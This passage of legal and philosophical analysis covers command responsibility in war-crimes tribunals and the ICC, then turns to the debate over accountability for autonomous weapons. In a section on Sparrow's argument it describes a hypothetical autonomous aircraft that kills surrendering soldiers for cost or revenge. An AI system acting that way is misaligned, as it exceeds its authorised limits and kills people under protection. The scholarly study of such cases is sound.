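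The tribunals also distinguished between knowing about the general situation in a country and having information that one's own subordinates might commit crimes. This makes the test stricter than the example of the drunken soldiers might suggest. A mayor in Rwanda in 1994 almost certainly knew that people were killing Tutsis, but prosecutors still had to show that he had information pointing to his own subordinates.

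How far the judges removed negligence from the doctrine is debatable. The colonel who leaves the complaint unopened does not actually know of the platoon's brutality, and most criminal lawyers would call his fault negligence. In its commentary on a draft international criminal code, the UN's International Law Commission said that it chose the phrase "had reason to know" to secure an objective interpretation, one that does not depend on what the superior himself concluded. IWPR, a news service that covered the trials, reported that command responsibility had become "a crime of omission or negligence". The tribunals ruled out convicting a commander for negligence when no alarming information was available to him. Once some is available, a commander who fails to draw the obvious conclusion risks conviction.

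### How alarming the information must be

Later appeals addressed what a warning must contain and how large the risk must be. Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison in Bosnia where guards beat and tortured inmates. In 2003 the appeal judges held that information about beatings was not automatically information about torture, which legally requires a prohibited purpose, such as extracting a confession. To be held responsible for torture, a superior must therefore have had some warning, however general, that his subordinates might be beating people for such a purpose.

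In December 1991, forces under Pavle Strugar's command shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik while attacking Srđ, a nearby hill. They had shelled the town unlawfully before. At his trial, the judges found that before the attack Strugar had notice of a "real and obvious prospect" that they would do so again, but considered this insufficient. They thought he had the required mental state only after the attack began, when the risk had become clear and strong.

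The appeal judges ruled in 2008 that this was a mistake. Information puts a superior on notice if it is alarming enough to justify further inquiry, even if it does not show a strong risk or substantial likelihood of crimes. The ruling moved the start of Strugar's duty to before the first shell was fired, when he could still have changed the orders or the troops.

In the same year the appeal judges held that a superior who knows of a crime and leaves it unpunished does not automatically have reason to know that the same people will offend again. A court must look at the circumstances. It may take into account that soldiers are likely to interpret their commander's inaction as acceptance, or even encouragement, and that this increases the risk of further crimes.

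### Necessary and reasonable measures

Once a superior has reason to know of a crime, the measures he must take depend on how much control he has. The Case Matrix Network quotes the 2011 appeal ruling in the case of Théoneste Bagosora, a Rwandan colonel. The judges held that necessary and reasonable measures are those within a commander's competence, as shown by the degree of effective control he had over his subordinates. They also held that a crisis does not relieve him of the duty to take those measures.

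The law thus avoids demanding the impossible, which Justice Murphy had accused Yamashita's trial of doing. An officer who cannot punish anyone may have to report the crimes, while one who can replace a unit's leaders may have to replace them. The duties to prevent and to punish are also separate. If a commander had reason to know that his men were going to kill prisoners, he cannot make up for failing to act by having them arrested afterwards.

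### No superior's guilt without a subordinate's crime

Naser Orić's appeal shows that a court can find that terrible crimes occurred and that a commander knew about them, and still have no basis to convict him. In 1992 and 1993, when Srebrenica was under siege and full of refugees, guards at two buildings there and outsiders they let in beat Serb detainees and killed several of them. The trial judges convicted Orić in 2006 of failing to prevent murder and cruel treatment and sentenced him to two years. IWPR's *Oric Acquitted in Appeals Hearing* reports that he went free at once because he had already spent three years in custody.

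The trial judges never found that the killers or the guards were Orić's subordinates. They linked him to the crimes through the military police, which he controlled and which had a duty to protect the detainees. The only member they identified as responsible was its commander, Atif Krdžić. They described Krdžić as conspicuously absent from the two buildings at a time that "coincided" with more killings, but they did not explain what crime he had committed.

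The ICTY appeal judges considered the possible grounds for holding Krdžić responsible for the murders. He had not committed them himself, and nobody had shown that he controlled the guards. His absence could not count as silent encouragement, because in earlier cases that theory had depended on a person in authority standing by at the scene. He could have aided the crimes by failing to act, but only if his omission had a substantial effect on them and he knew that it was helping the perpetrators. The trial judges had made neither finding, and the fact that he was absent during the killings did not show that his absence had contributed to them.

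This alone was enough to overturn the conviction, but the appeal judges also found an error in how the trial judges had assessed Orić's state of mind. The trial judges had asked whether he knew that guards were mistreating and killing prisoners, when they should have asked whether he knew or had reason to know of Krdžić's own criminal conduct. Prosecutors argued that in a prison there is no difference between the two. The appeal judges accepted that a court may sometimes infer knowledge of a person's guilt from knowledge of the crime, but the trial judges had not drawn that inference.

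Orić's acquittal rested on a lack of evidence as well as on gaps in the trial judges' reasoning. According to Detektor's *ICTY Naser Oric Acquitted of Guilt* (2008), the appeal judges concluded that prosecutors could not point to any evidence that his subordinates were criminally responsible. Prosecutors also asked the court to treat the guards themselves as Orić's subordinates, but they had not pleaded this in the indictment.

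The ruling does not require prosecutors to try the subordinate, and he need not have carried out the crime himself if he planned, ordered or assisted it. But there must be a subordinate who is criminally responsible. This condition is easy to meet when soldiers massacre villagers, because at least one of them is plainly guilty even if nobody knows his name. It is hard to meet when the people between the commander and the deaths were absent, careless or ineffective but committed no crime.

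### Crimes committed before the commander took over

Amir Kubura became acting commander of a Bosnian army brigade on 1 April 1993. Prosecutors charged him over killings that the brigade's soldiers had allegedly committed at Dusina on 26 January, more than two months before he took command. They argued that once he was in command and knew or had reason to know of the killings, he had a duty to punish the killers. They did not suggest that he could have prevented the killings.

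The question reached the appeal judges before the trial, in a case named after Kubura's co-defendant, Enver Hadžihasanović. In the ICTY's *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal Challenging Jurisdiction in Relation to Command Responsibility* (2003), the judges ruled for Kubura by three votes to two. The majority found no state practice or legal opinion that made a commander criminally liable for crimes committed before he took command. Additional Protocol I refers to a subordinate who "was committing or was going to commit" a breach, and the statute of the International Criminal Court has similar wording. The majority found the point difficult and thought reasonable people could disagree about it, but held that such doubt must favour the accused.

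The ruling is hard to fault as legal method, since the tribunal could not create crimes after the event, but it is less attractive as policy. The duty to punish arises only after a crime, and by then the officer who was in charge may have been transferred or killed. If his successor has no criminal duty to act, a unit can escape the doctrine because it changed commanders at the right moment. Trial judges in an earlier case had said that a new commander does inherit the duty to punish, and the two dissenting judges, Mohamed Shahabuddeen and David Hunt, thought that existing principles already covered him. The appeal judges nonetheless repeated the majority's rule in 2013 in the case of Momčilo Perišić, in a passage collected by the Case Matrix Network.

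In the same decision, the judges unanimously widened the doctrine to cover civil wars. The defence had argued that command responsibility applied only in wars between states, since Additional Protocol II, the treaty on civil wars, does not mention it. The judges held that every organised armed force needs a responsible command, and that criminal liability is the means of enforcing that requirement. A commander's duties come from his position over his troops, so they apply in both kinds of war.

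### The subordinate's crime or a separate offence?

If a lieutenant's men murder prisoners and he does nothing, a court might convict him of murder or of neglecting his duty as an officer. The tribunals were never consistent about which. In the Čelebići case, the trial judges called the doctrine a kind of "vicarious responsibility", meaning liability for someone else's wrong. The ICTY appeal judges disliked the phrase because it suggested strict liability. Yet they described the superior in one passage as responsible for the commission of the crimes, and said in another that he "would be tried for failure to act".

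Meloni (2007), in *Command Responsibility*, asks whether the superior is punished as an accomplice by omission or as the perpetrator of a separate offence of dereliction of duty. She detects a recent change of approach at the ICTY, which the Halilović trial judges had stated most clearly in 2005. After surveying the earlier cases, they concluded that a commander is responsible for his own omission and does not share the responsibility of those who committed the crimes. But the gravity of the subordinates' crimes should affect how severely a court judges his failure to act.

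The case for a separate offence is strongest when a superior only failed to punish. He cannot have contributed to a murder that he first heard of the next morning, so it is strange to call him a murderer. Genocide raises a similar problem. It requires an intention to destroy a group, but under the tribunals' rulings a superior need only know, or have reason to know, that his subordinate has that intention. He can therefore be convicted of the gravest crime in law even though he may not have wanted anyone to die.

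The statutes, however, gave the judges power over listed crimes such as murder and genocide, and dereliction of duty was not on the list. Article 7(3) is among the rules on how a person becomes responsible for the listed crimes, alongside ordering and assisting them. Prosecutors made a related objection in Orić's case, complaining that the trial judges had convicted him of a "separate offence" of failing to discharge his duty to prevent crimes. They also challenged his two-year sentence. He was later acquitted, so there was no conviction on which to decide the point.

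The choice also affects cases like Kubura's. If the superior's offence is his own neglect, it is easier to hold him liable for ignoring a crime committed before he took command, as Judge Shahabuddeen reasoned in his dissent. Under either view, a subordinate must still be guilty of a crime. The Halilović judges wanted to measure a commander's failure against his subordinates' crimes, and in Orić's case the prosecution had not proved any such crime.

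## The International Criminal Court's rule and the Bemba acquittal, 1998–2018

States adopted the Rome Statute in July 1998, four months before the Čelebići trial judgment, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) came into being in 2002. The statute's drafters could write a new rule on superiors, while the tribunals' judges had to look for the law in old cases. The new rule, Article 28, is longer and more detailed than the tribunals' provisions.

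The article also defines more firmly what a guilty superior is guilty of. The tribunals' statutes only denied him an excuse, while Article 28 makes him criminally responsible "for crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court" that his forces commit. ICC judge Chile Eboe-Osuji pointed out in *Concurring Separate Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji* (2018) that dereliction of duty is not one of those crimes. On his reading, a court that convicts a commander under Article 28 convicts him of his soldiers' crimes, not of neglecting his duty.

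### Article 28, phrase by phrase

The military rule, as published by Public.Law, covers commanders and anyone "effectively acting as a military commander", including rebel leaders who hold no rank. They are responsible for crimes by "forces" under their effective command and control, or effective authority and control. The tribunals' statutes used "subordinate" instead of "forces", and lawyers later asked whether the new word could include a machine. The required degree of control seems to be the same as in the tribunals' test of material ability.

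The ICC's rule covers a commander who actually knew of his forces' crimes, whether under way or imminent, and also one who in the circumstances "should have known" of them. States had rejected "should have known" when they drafted Additional Protocol I, and the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to read it into its own statute. In 2009 the ICC's pre-trial judges, who decide whether a case goes to trial, read the phrase as requiring commanders to find out what their troops are doing, even if they have received no warning. On that reading, the colonel who never set up a reporting system could be guilty at the ICC, although he would not be liable under the Čelebići rule.

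The crimes must also have occurred "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise control properly, a phrase that the tribunals' statutes lack. Finally, under Article 28, the commander must have failed to take all "necessary and reasonable" measures within his power to prevent the crimes, repress them or refer them to the authorities who can investigate and prosecute.

Civilian superiors, such as a defence minister or a company director, face a separate and more lenient test. Article 28(b), as quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, requires that they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. This standard is closer to recklessness than to negligence. The crimes must also concern activities within the superior's responsibility and control. Alfred Musema, the tea-factory director, might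 have argued at the ICC that massacring refugees was outside the factory's activities.

| Point | Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | ICC | Is a conviction easier at the ICC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's knowledge | Knew, or had alarming information available | Knew, or should have known | Easier, if the phrase includes a duty to find out |
| Civilian's knowledge | Same wording as for commanders | Knew, or consciously disregarded clear information | Harder |
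| Subject of a civilian's responsibility | No separate condition | Activities within the civilian's responsibility and control | Harder |
| Link between failure and crime | No proof of causation | Crimes "as a result of" the failure | Harder, if the phrase means causation |
| Measures | Necessary and reasonable ones, to prevent or punish | All necessary and reasonable ones, to prevent, repress or refer | About the same |

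### Bemba's troops in the Central African Republic

The ICC's leading case on Article 28 concerned Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), a party with its own army in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2002 he sent troops across the border to help Ange-Félix Patassé, the president of the Central African Republic, put down a rebellion, while he mostly remained in Congo. The troops stayed until March 2003, and some of them murdered, raped and robbed civilians.

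In response to reports of crimes by his troops, Bemba warned them in a speech, set up inquiries, wrote to the UN's representative in the Central African Republic, and convened a court-martial that convicted seven soldiers.

The trial judges heard 77 witnesses. On 21 March 2016 they convicted Bemba of murder and rape, as both war crimes and crimes against humanity, and of pillaging as a war crime. *Prosecutor v. Bemba*, in the International Law Reports, records the verdict as unanimous. The judges found that he actually knew of the crimes, so they did not have to decide what "should have known" means. They called his measures a "grossly inadequate response" and concluded that he had acted mainly to protect the MLC's image. He could have trained his men properly, paid and fed them, kept them away from civilians or withdrawn them sooner. In June 2016 the judges sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

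### The acquittal

On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges reversed the conviction by three votes to two. The International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) rests on two grounds, the first of which is procedural. Many of the criminal acts in the verdict fell outside the charges, so the majority discontinued the case on those acts. One murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging remained.

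On the remaining crimes, the majority held that the trial judges had misjudged whether Bemba took all necessary and reasonable measures. A commander does not have to take every conceivable step. He may weigh costs and benefits, including the effect on military operations, and choose the least disruptive measure that he can reasonably expect to work. Judges must identify the concrete steps that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken in his position, rather than compare the crimes, in hindsight, with a list of things he might have done.

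The majority then found seven errors. In the best-known finding, it said the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties a "remote commander" faces with troops in a foreign country. One witness had described an inquiry that included Central African members because they knew the language and could approach local people more easily. The majority took this as evidence that Bemba's power to investigate abroad was limited.

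The Appeals Chamber also ruled that a commander is to blame for an independent inquiry's flaws only if they are serious, he knows of them, and he has both the practical ability and the authority to correct them. Wanting to protect his army's reputation does not make his measures inadequate. The trial judges should have indicated roughly how many crimes the troops committed, because measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might still have been adequate against 20. They also should not have relied on Bemba's failure to redeploy the troops, because prosecutors had never told him that this was part of the case against him.

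### The dissent and the critics

Judges Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański would have upheld the conviction. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*, they argued that the majority had overturned findings from a trial of almost four years after looking at a small fraction of the evidence. Appeal judges normally ask whether a reasonable trial court could have reached a finding, but the majority asked whether anyone could reasonably doubt it, which gives the trial judges little deference.

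The dissenters drew the opposite conclusion from the mixed inquiry, which they thought showed that Bemba could overcome the difficulties of investigating abroad. They added that he had not pointed to any investigation he had tried and found impossible. They were also unimpressed by a letter in which he had supposedly asked the Central African prime minister for an international inquiry. A witness remembered the decision to send it but had not seen it, and nobody produced it in court. The majority did not decide whether he had sent the letter, but faulted the trial judges for ignoring it.

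The dissenters are persuasive on the evidence about remoteness. Bemba set up two missions on foreign soil during a war, so he could evidently investigate there, even if with difficulty. The majority's objection to hindsight is harder to dismiss, but the trial judges had named particular measures, and the majority never assessed for itself which were feasible.

Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that a general distinction based on location would let distant commanders shirk their duties. An expert in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the words "all" and "necessary" justify high expectations of commanders, and that the majority set the bar "quite low".

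The judgment gives remote commanders less protection than its critics fear, though. Eboe-Osuji, whose vote the majority needed, wrote that distance is only one circumstance and would not by itself make a commander innocent. He at first favoured a retrial but then voted to acquit. The measures Bemba took left Eboe-Osuji with "grave doubt" that Bemba had connived in the crimes or condoned them. Two prosecution witnesses said crimes decreased after Bemba's speech, although two saw no improvement and one said things got worse.

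Part of the difficulty the majority described was getting access to witnesses and places, and not every distant commander has that problem. An officer who commands drone crews from another continent may have the video and flight logs on his own servers. If a crew deliberately attacks civilians, he can investigate without asking a foreign government for help. He could still use the majority's cost-benefit reasoning to justify replacing the crew and keeping the other drones flying, if he could reasonably expect that to prevent further crimes.

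The other two judges in the majority wanted to narrow the doctrine further. In a separate opinion published by the International Criminal Court (2018), Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison wrote that controlling soldiers is mainly the job of their immediate commander. In their view, a general must make sure that the officers directly below him do that job, and replace or support those who fail. They thought that awareness of a "generic risk" of crimes was not enough to establish a commander's knowledge, since every military operation carries such a risk. They regarded "should have known" as a separate accusation that a commander failed to follow up on information he had. That reading seems closer to the Čelebići test than to the active duty the pre-trial judges had described, and the appeal judgment did not choose between them.

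### Must the failure have caused the crimes?

The five appeal judges also could not agree on what "as a result of" means. Prosecutors argued that the phrase explains why the commander is responsible and does not require his failure to have caused anything. The English text allows both readings, but the French and Chinese versions seem closer to the prosecutors' reading.

Van den Wyngaert and Morrison rejected a causation requirement because Article 28 also punishes a commander for failing to report a past crime, which that failure cannot have caused. If causation were necessary, a commander could never be guilty of failing to report an isolated crime or the first in a series.

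Monageng and Hofmański replied that nobody should answer for a crime with which he has no personal connection. They accepted that a failure to punish cannot cause a past crime, but it can encourage later ones, and they would hold the commander responsible for those. They acknowledged that the Yugoslavia tribunal had rejected a causation requirement, but its statute did not contain the Rome Statute's phrase "as a result of".

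Judges who require causation disagree about how strong the causal link must be. In ordinary criminal law, a court often asks whether the harm would have happened but for the accused's conduct. The trial judges held that Article 28 requires less than this, but that Bemba's failures met the but-for test anyway. The pre-trial judges had asked only whether the failure increased the risk of the crimes. *Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner* (2016) required a "high probability" that proper control would have prevented them, and the two dissenters on appeal adopted her test. Another trial judge, Kuniko Ozaki, asked whether the crimes were a reasonably foreseeable result.

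Suppose there is a 60% chance that a patrol will kill its prisoners, and a clear order from the commander would reduce it to 40%. He gives no order and the patrol kills them. His silence left the risk higher than it should have been, which may satisfy the pre-trial judges. But if the order could only have helped, there is a one-in-three chance that it would have saved these prisoners (20 of the 60 percentage points), so he would be acquitted under Steiner's test. If the order would have reduced the risk to 5%, the chance would be 11 in 12 and he would probably be guilty.

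Judges Van den Wyngaert and Morrison objected to the idea of increased risk. They argued that if the risk was 60% both before and after a commander failed to act, he had not increased it. But the law requires a commander to be competent, and his failure did increase the risk compared with what it would have been if he had acted competently.

Eboe-Osuji also wanted a causal link, but a looser one, and he located the commander's fault partly in having trained, armed and deployed dangerous men. Three of the five judges therefore favoured some form of causation, but they did not agree on a test, and the judgment contains no ruling on the point. The court's next major trials of commanders did not settle it, because judges convicted Bosco Ntaganda in 2019 and Dominic Ongwen in 2021 for their own part in crimes rather than under Article 28, which prosecutors had pleaded as an alternative.

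### States outside the court

The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Turkey have not joined the ICC. The Harop comes from Israel and the Kargu-2 from Turkey. The court can normally try only crimes committed on a member state's territory or by a member's nationals. The UN Security Council can refer other situations to it, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto a referral.

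The court still has jurisdiction over officers from these countries who commit crimes on the territory of a state that accepts its authority. In March 2024 it issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network, and cited Article 28 among the grounds. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect is guilty. The court can confirm charges against an absent suspect, as it did with the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony in 2025, but it cannot try either of the Russians unless he surrenders or someone hands him over.

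The ICC also leaves a case to national courts if they are genuinely willing and able to handle it. Most commanders who face trial will therefore be tried at home, under rules that may differ from Article 28. American law has more than one standard for what a commander must have known. The court-martial of Captain Medina required actual knowledge, but the Military Commissions Act of 2009, which applies to foreign enemy fighters, also covers a superior who "should have known".

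National law can also punish a commander for neglect alone. Eboe-Osuji noted that some countries treat dereliction of duty as a separate offence, and American military law punishes it even when it is only negligent. The penalties are far lighter than for a war crime, but the prosecutor does not have to prove that any subordinate committed one.

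## The claim that no one would be responsible, 2004–2015

The judges in Bemba's case disagreed about what connects a commander to his soldiers' crimes, but they could assume that soldiers had committed crimes. Philosophers had already begun to ask who, if anyone, is responsible when a machine causes harm and there may be no human offender. Their first examples were lifts and planetary rovers rather than weapons.

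### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. An operating manual therefore transfers responsibility from a machine's maker to its user, because the user then knows what to expect. Someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

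Machines that learn do not fit this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the terrain it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses these records to choose its route. The rover falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on its experience on Mars. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible.

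Andreas Matthias describes engineers losing control in stages. They can read a conventional program line by line and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so they can only infer its contents by testing it. If the machine keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. A lift system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes to improve, so its designer must permit them.

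Engineers may still know how often a machine fails. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote, arguing that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this does not guarantee against errors. That argument does not settle criminal responsibility, because a person can be reckless about a known risk without knowing which lift will fail. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. He wants both law and moral practice to adapt to learning machines, which he thinks society can no longer do without, and does not propose banning them.

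### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a stricter conclusion about weapons. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft's artificial intelligence recognises the surrender but calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it wants revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument has four premises:

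1. A just war requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent, because they could neither predict nor control what an autonomous machine would choose.
3. The commander is not responsible, because his orders influence the machine's choice of target but do not determine it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.

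It follows that using such weapons in war is wrong.

Sparrow defends the requirement that someone be responsible as the least respect we owe an enemy. Without it, he writes, we treat the enemy "like vermin". Relatives are entitled to know who killed a person and why, and prosecutors need someone to charge. He allows for accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave no one responsible, including, in his view, anti-personnel mines. The principle is attractive but ambiguous. It could mean that someone must answer for each death, or only for the decision to use the weapon. An officer can explain to a widow why he sent a drone to attack a road, even if he cannot explain why it struck her husband's car.

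Sparrow excuses the programmers by comparing them to parents whose children have left home. He also argues that manufacturers who disclose a weapon's limitations pass the responsibility to those who use it anyway. This second argument is awkward for him because it implies that a commander who has read the warning is responsible after all.

Sparrow's argument depends mainly on his claim that the commander would not be responsible. He concedes that if "autonomous" only means unpredictable, the commander resembles an artillery officer, who accepts when he fires that some shells may miss. He thinks the comparison fails once a machine really chooses its own targets. But a drone can mistake a refugee's car for an army truck without choosing in this strong sense, and it still fits the definition of an autonomous weapon used in the Geneva talks. Also, if the machine's choices relieve the commander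 of responsibility, then he is not responsible even when it destroys the enemy tanks he sent it to destroy, which is implausible. These objections do not affect the more modest claim that it is unjust to punish an officer for something he could not have foreseen, however the weapon works.

Most people would agree that the machine itself is not responsible. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, imprisoning it or destroying it, and argues that none of these would be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that moved us. If it could, we would have to mourn it as we would a soldier, and sending it to war would no longer spare lives.

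Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently of their commanders but are too young to bear the blame. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to recruit children under fifteen or use them in fighting, so the recruiter is guilty whatever the child does. States could similarly make it a crime to deploy certain autonomous weapons, but a court could not convict anyone of it until they did.

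### From an ethical objection to a legal one

The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch took up the argument in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which it wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons, mainly because Human Rights Watch believed they could not comply with IHL, with accountability as a supporting argument. It considered Sparrow's candidates for responsibility, added the manufacturer and found them all "unsatisfactory". Human Rights Watch thought that holding any of the humans liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that punishing the robot would be impossible. Sparrow had asked who deserved the blame, but Human Rights Watch was more concerned that, without punishment, the law would not deter violations or give victims justice.

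Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, brought the problem to governments the next spring in a report to the Human Rights Council (2013). He warned of a "responsibility vacuum" that would grant impunity for all use of these weapons. He considered command responsibility as a solution, but questioned whether commanders would understand the software well enough to deserve criminal liability. If a weapon's nature makes responsibility for its consequences impossible, he wrote, its use should count as "unethical and unlawful".

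Heyns went further than Sparrow in using the word "unlawful", and he supported it by citing Sparrow's article and another work on robot ethics, not a treaty. States must prosecute grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, but that duty applies only when someone has committed one. It does not require states to avoid weapons whose failures leave no one to prosecute.

Heyns was also less certain than his warning suggests. He suggested that states could name the responsible person before each use, install recording devices and review the footage after every lethal attack. They could also divide responsibility among several people or amend the rules on command responsibility. If any of these measures worked, the responsibility vacuum would be due to the current rules rather than the weapons themselves.

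### *Mind the Gap*

*Mind the Gap* (2015), which Human Rights Watch again wrote with the Harvard clinic, gives the fullest legal version of the argument. It uses "criminal act" for anything that would be a crime if someone did it with intent, so the term includes a stray shell that hits civilians.

On direct responsibility, Human Rights Watch argues that operators and commanders would be guilty only if they deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime, such as killing civilians. If it attacked civilians unforeseeably, they would have neither ordered nor intended the attack. Human Rights Watch reaches the same result whether it compares the weapon to a soldier or to a gun. It adds that even where somebody was guilty, the operator and the programmer could each blame the other. The insistence on intent is the weakest part of this analysis, because it ignores the fact that the tribunals also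 accepted recklessness, a point later writers took up.

Human Rights Watch treats the weapon as the commander's subordinate and finds four obstacles to command responsibility. A machine has no guilty mind, so it cannot commit the crime for which the commander would answer. The commander may have had no warning of what it would attack. He cannot punish it, and may be unable to stop it if it acts too fast or loses contact with its operators. For the same reasons, he may lack effective control over it.

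If the machine is the only subordinate involved, the absence of a crime is enough to defeat the case, as it was in Orić's appeal. Whether the commander had warning depends more on the facts. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful attack would put a commander on notice about every robot with the same programming. It probably should, at least until the robots learn different things, because copies of a program, unlike soldiers in a platoon, share the same faults. But the commander would be innocent of that first attack, and the robot could not go to prison for it as a soldier could for an unexpected murder. Human Rights Watch calls the time before any warning an "accountability-free period".

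The argument about speed and lost contact is less persuasive, since a commander can always prevent an attack by not launching the weapon. Human Rights Watch admits this in a footnote, but replies that holding the weapon back when no crime is foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it. That reply applies only to a commander who had no warning, because one who foresaw the crime could easily have prevented it.

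Programmers and manufacturers would escape conviction for much the same reason as operators. In most cases, they would not intend the unlawful attack or even foresee it. They might also know less than the commander about the conditions in which the weapon would operate.

### Suing the army or the manufacturer

Human Rights Watch also examines whether victims could sue, since civil courts can award damages for negligence. It concentrates on the United States, which is a leader in the technology and has a reputation for favouring plaintiffs. It reasons that victims who failed there would be unlikely to succeed elsewhere.

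The Federal Tort Claims Act waives part of the US government's immunity from lawsuits. The government remains immune for policy decisions, for combat activities in wartime and for claims that arise in a foreign country, and an autonomous weapon used in a war abroad could fall under all three exceptions. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down the civilian airliner Iran Air Flight 655. The passengers' heirs sued the government and the weapon's manufacturer, but their claims against both failed under the combat exception. A military contractor has a further defence if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon conformed to them and the contractor did not conceal a known danger.

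Without these immunities, victims would still have to prove that the weapon was defective. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but not when a weapon kills civilians, because IHL permits some incidental deaths and the weapon may have worked as its makers intended. Plaintiffs would need expensive experts to show that the design was faulty, and perhaps a safer alternative for comparison, which may not exist for a new kind of weapon.

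Human Rights Watch considers a no-fault scheme, like the American one for vaccine injuries, that would compensate victims without proof of a defect. It doubts that many governments would agree to one, and objects that paying victims without blaming anyone is not accountability.

The immunities have little to do with autonomy. A human crew shot down Flight 655, and the victims' heirs still lost their lawsuit. If autonomous weapons were banned, victims of every other American weapon would still face the same obstacles. The difficulty of proving a software defect is more specific to autonomous weapons, but it matters only if the immunities don't block the suit first.

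### The reply that someone decides to launch the weapon

Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, answered *Losing Humanity* within three months in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013). He argued that the conclusion about accountability in *Losing Humanity* rests on "a false premise", because a human must decide how to program the weapon even if no human controls a particular attack. A few months later, he and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, repeated the argument in *Out of the loop* (2013) and added that a human must also decide "when to launch it".

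They begin with a programmer who programs the weapon to carry out a war crime. He is guilty, and so is his commander if the commander knew or should have known and did nothing. They think it more likely that an operator will use a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants in an area where the two are mixed. They hold that the operator has then committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, although the Rome Statute does not list that crime separately. Anyone who ordered the attack is guilty too, as is a superior who knew of it and neither stopped it nor acted against those responsible.

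In these examples the commander's subordinate is a person, either the programmer or the operator, while *Mind the Gap* treats the weapon as the subordinate. This difference explains much of the disagreement. A court could convict Schmitt and Thurnher's commander under the ordinary doctrine because a human subordinate has committed a crime. But in their examples, the subordinate is guilty because he is a programmer who wants the crime or an operator who has a plainly unsuitable weapon. The examples do not address a commander who had good reason to trust the drone.

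Schmitt and Thurnher also reject as "spurious" the idea that designers could be accountable for war crimes, unless they designed the weapon to commit one. But Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, writes in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) that the accountability of those who produce and program such weapons "must be clarified".

Marcus Schulzke replied directly to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, which locates responsibility across the military chain of command instead of in one person. His answer works better for moral responsibility than for criminal liability. Several officers may each deserve some of the blame, but a criminal court cannot combine their separate faults into one guilty mind.

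Human Rights Watch denied that launching an autonomous weapon would usually show criminal intent, though it never denied that people launch these weapons. Suppose tests have found that a drone misidentifies one civilian car in fifty as an army truck, and a commander who knows this sends it to attack army trucks on a road that also carries 100 civilian cars. On average it will strike two of the civilian cars, and if its errors are independent, the chance that it strikes at least one is about 87%. The commander decided to launch, as Schmitt and Thurnher would insist, but the drone usually identifies civilian cars correctly, and he may sincerely hope that it harms no civilians. By 2015 neither side had explained whether such a commander has the state of mind that a war crime requires.

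## Human control enters the Geneva talks, 2013–2023

In April 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's article on reviewing new weapons, proposed that international law require "meaningful human control" over every individual attack by an autonomous weapon. The rule would apply before the attack, so that someone would always know enough about the attack to answer for it. Diplomats in Geneva spent much of the next ten years arguing about that phrase and the alternatives to it.

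### A phrase from a British policy paper

Article 36's *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) was a reply to the British government. Lord Astor, a defence minister, had just told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" to let a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the system could properly assess distinction and proportionality.

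The two statements are compatible if "human control" means very little. Article 36 observed that somebody would always set some parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, and argued that this was not enough. It proposed three requirements for each attack. Planners and operators must have information about the target area, the likely effects and why the system has suggested a particular target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

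The parties to the CCW met that November. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked them what would count as meaningful human control. The parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons at an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, before the GGE took over.

The phrase spread quickly, but UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were leaving out the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, the phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. An officer who can switch off a fleet of drones at any moment controls the weapon system, but he may know nothing about the car one of them is about to hit.

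### Limits on area and time

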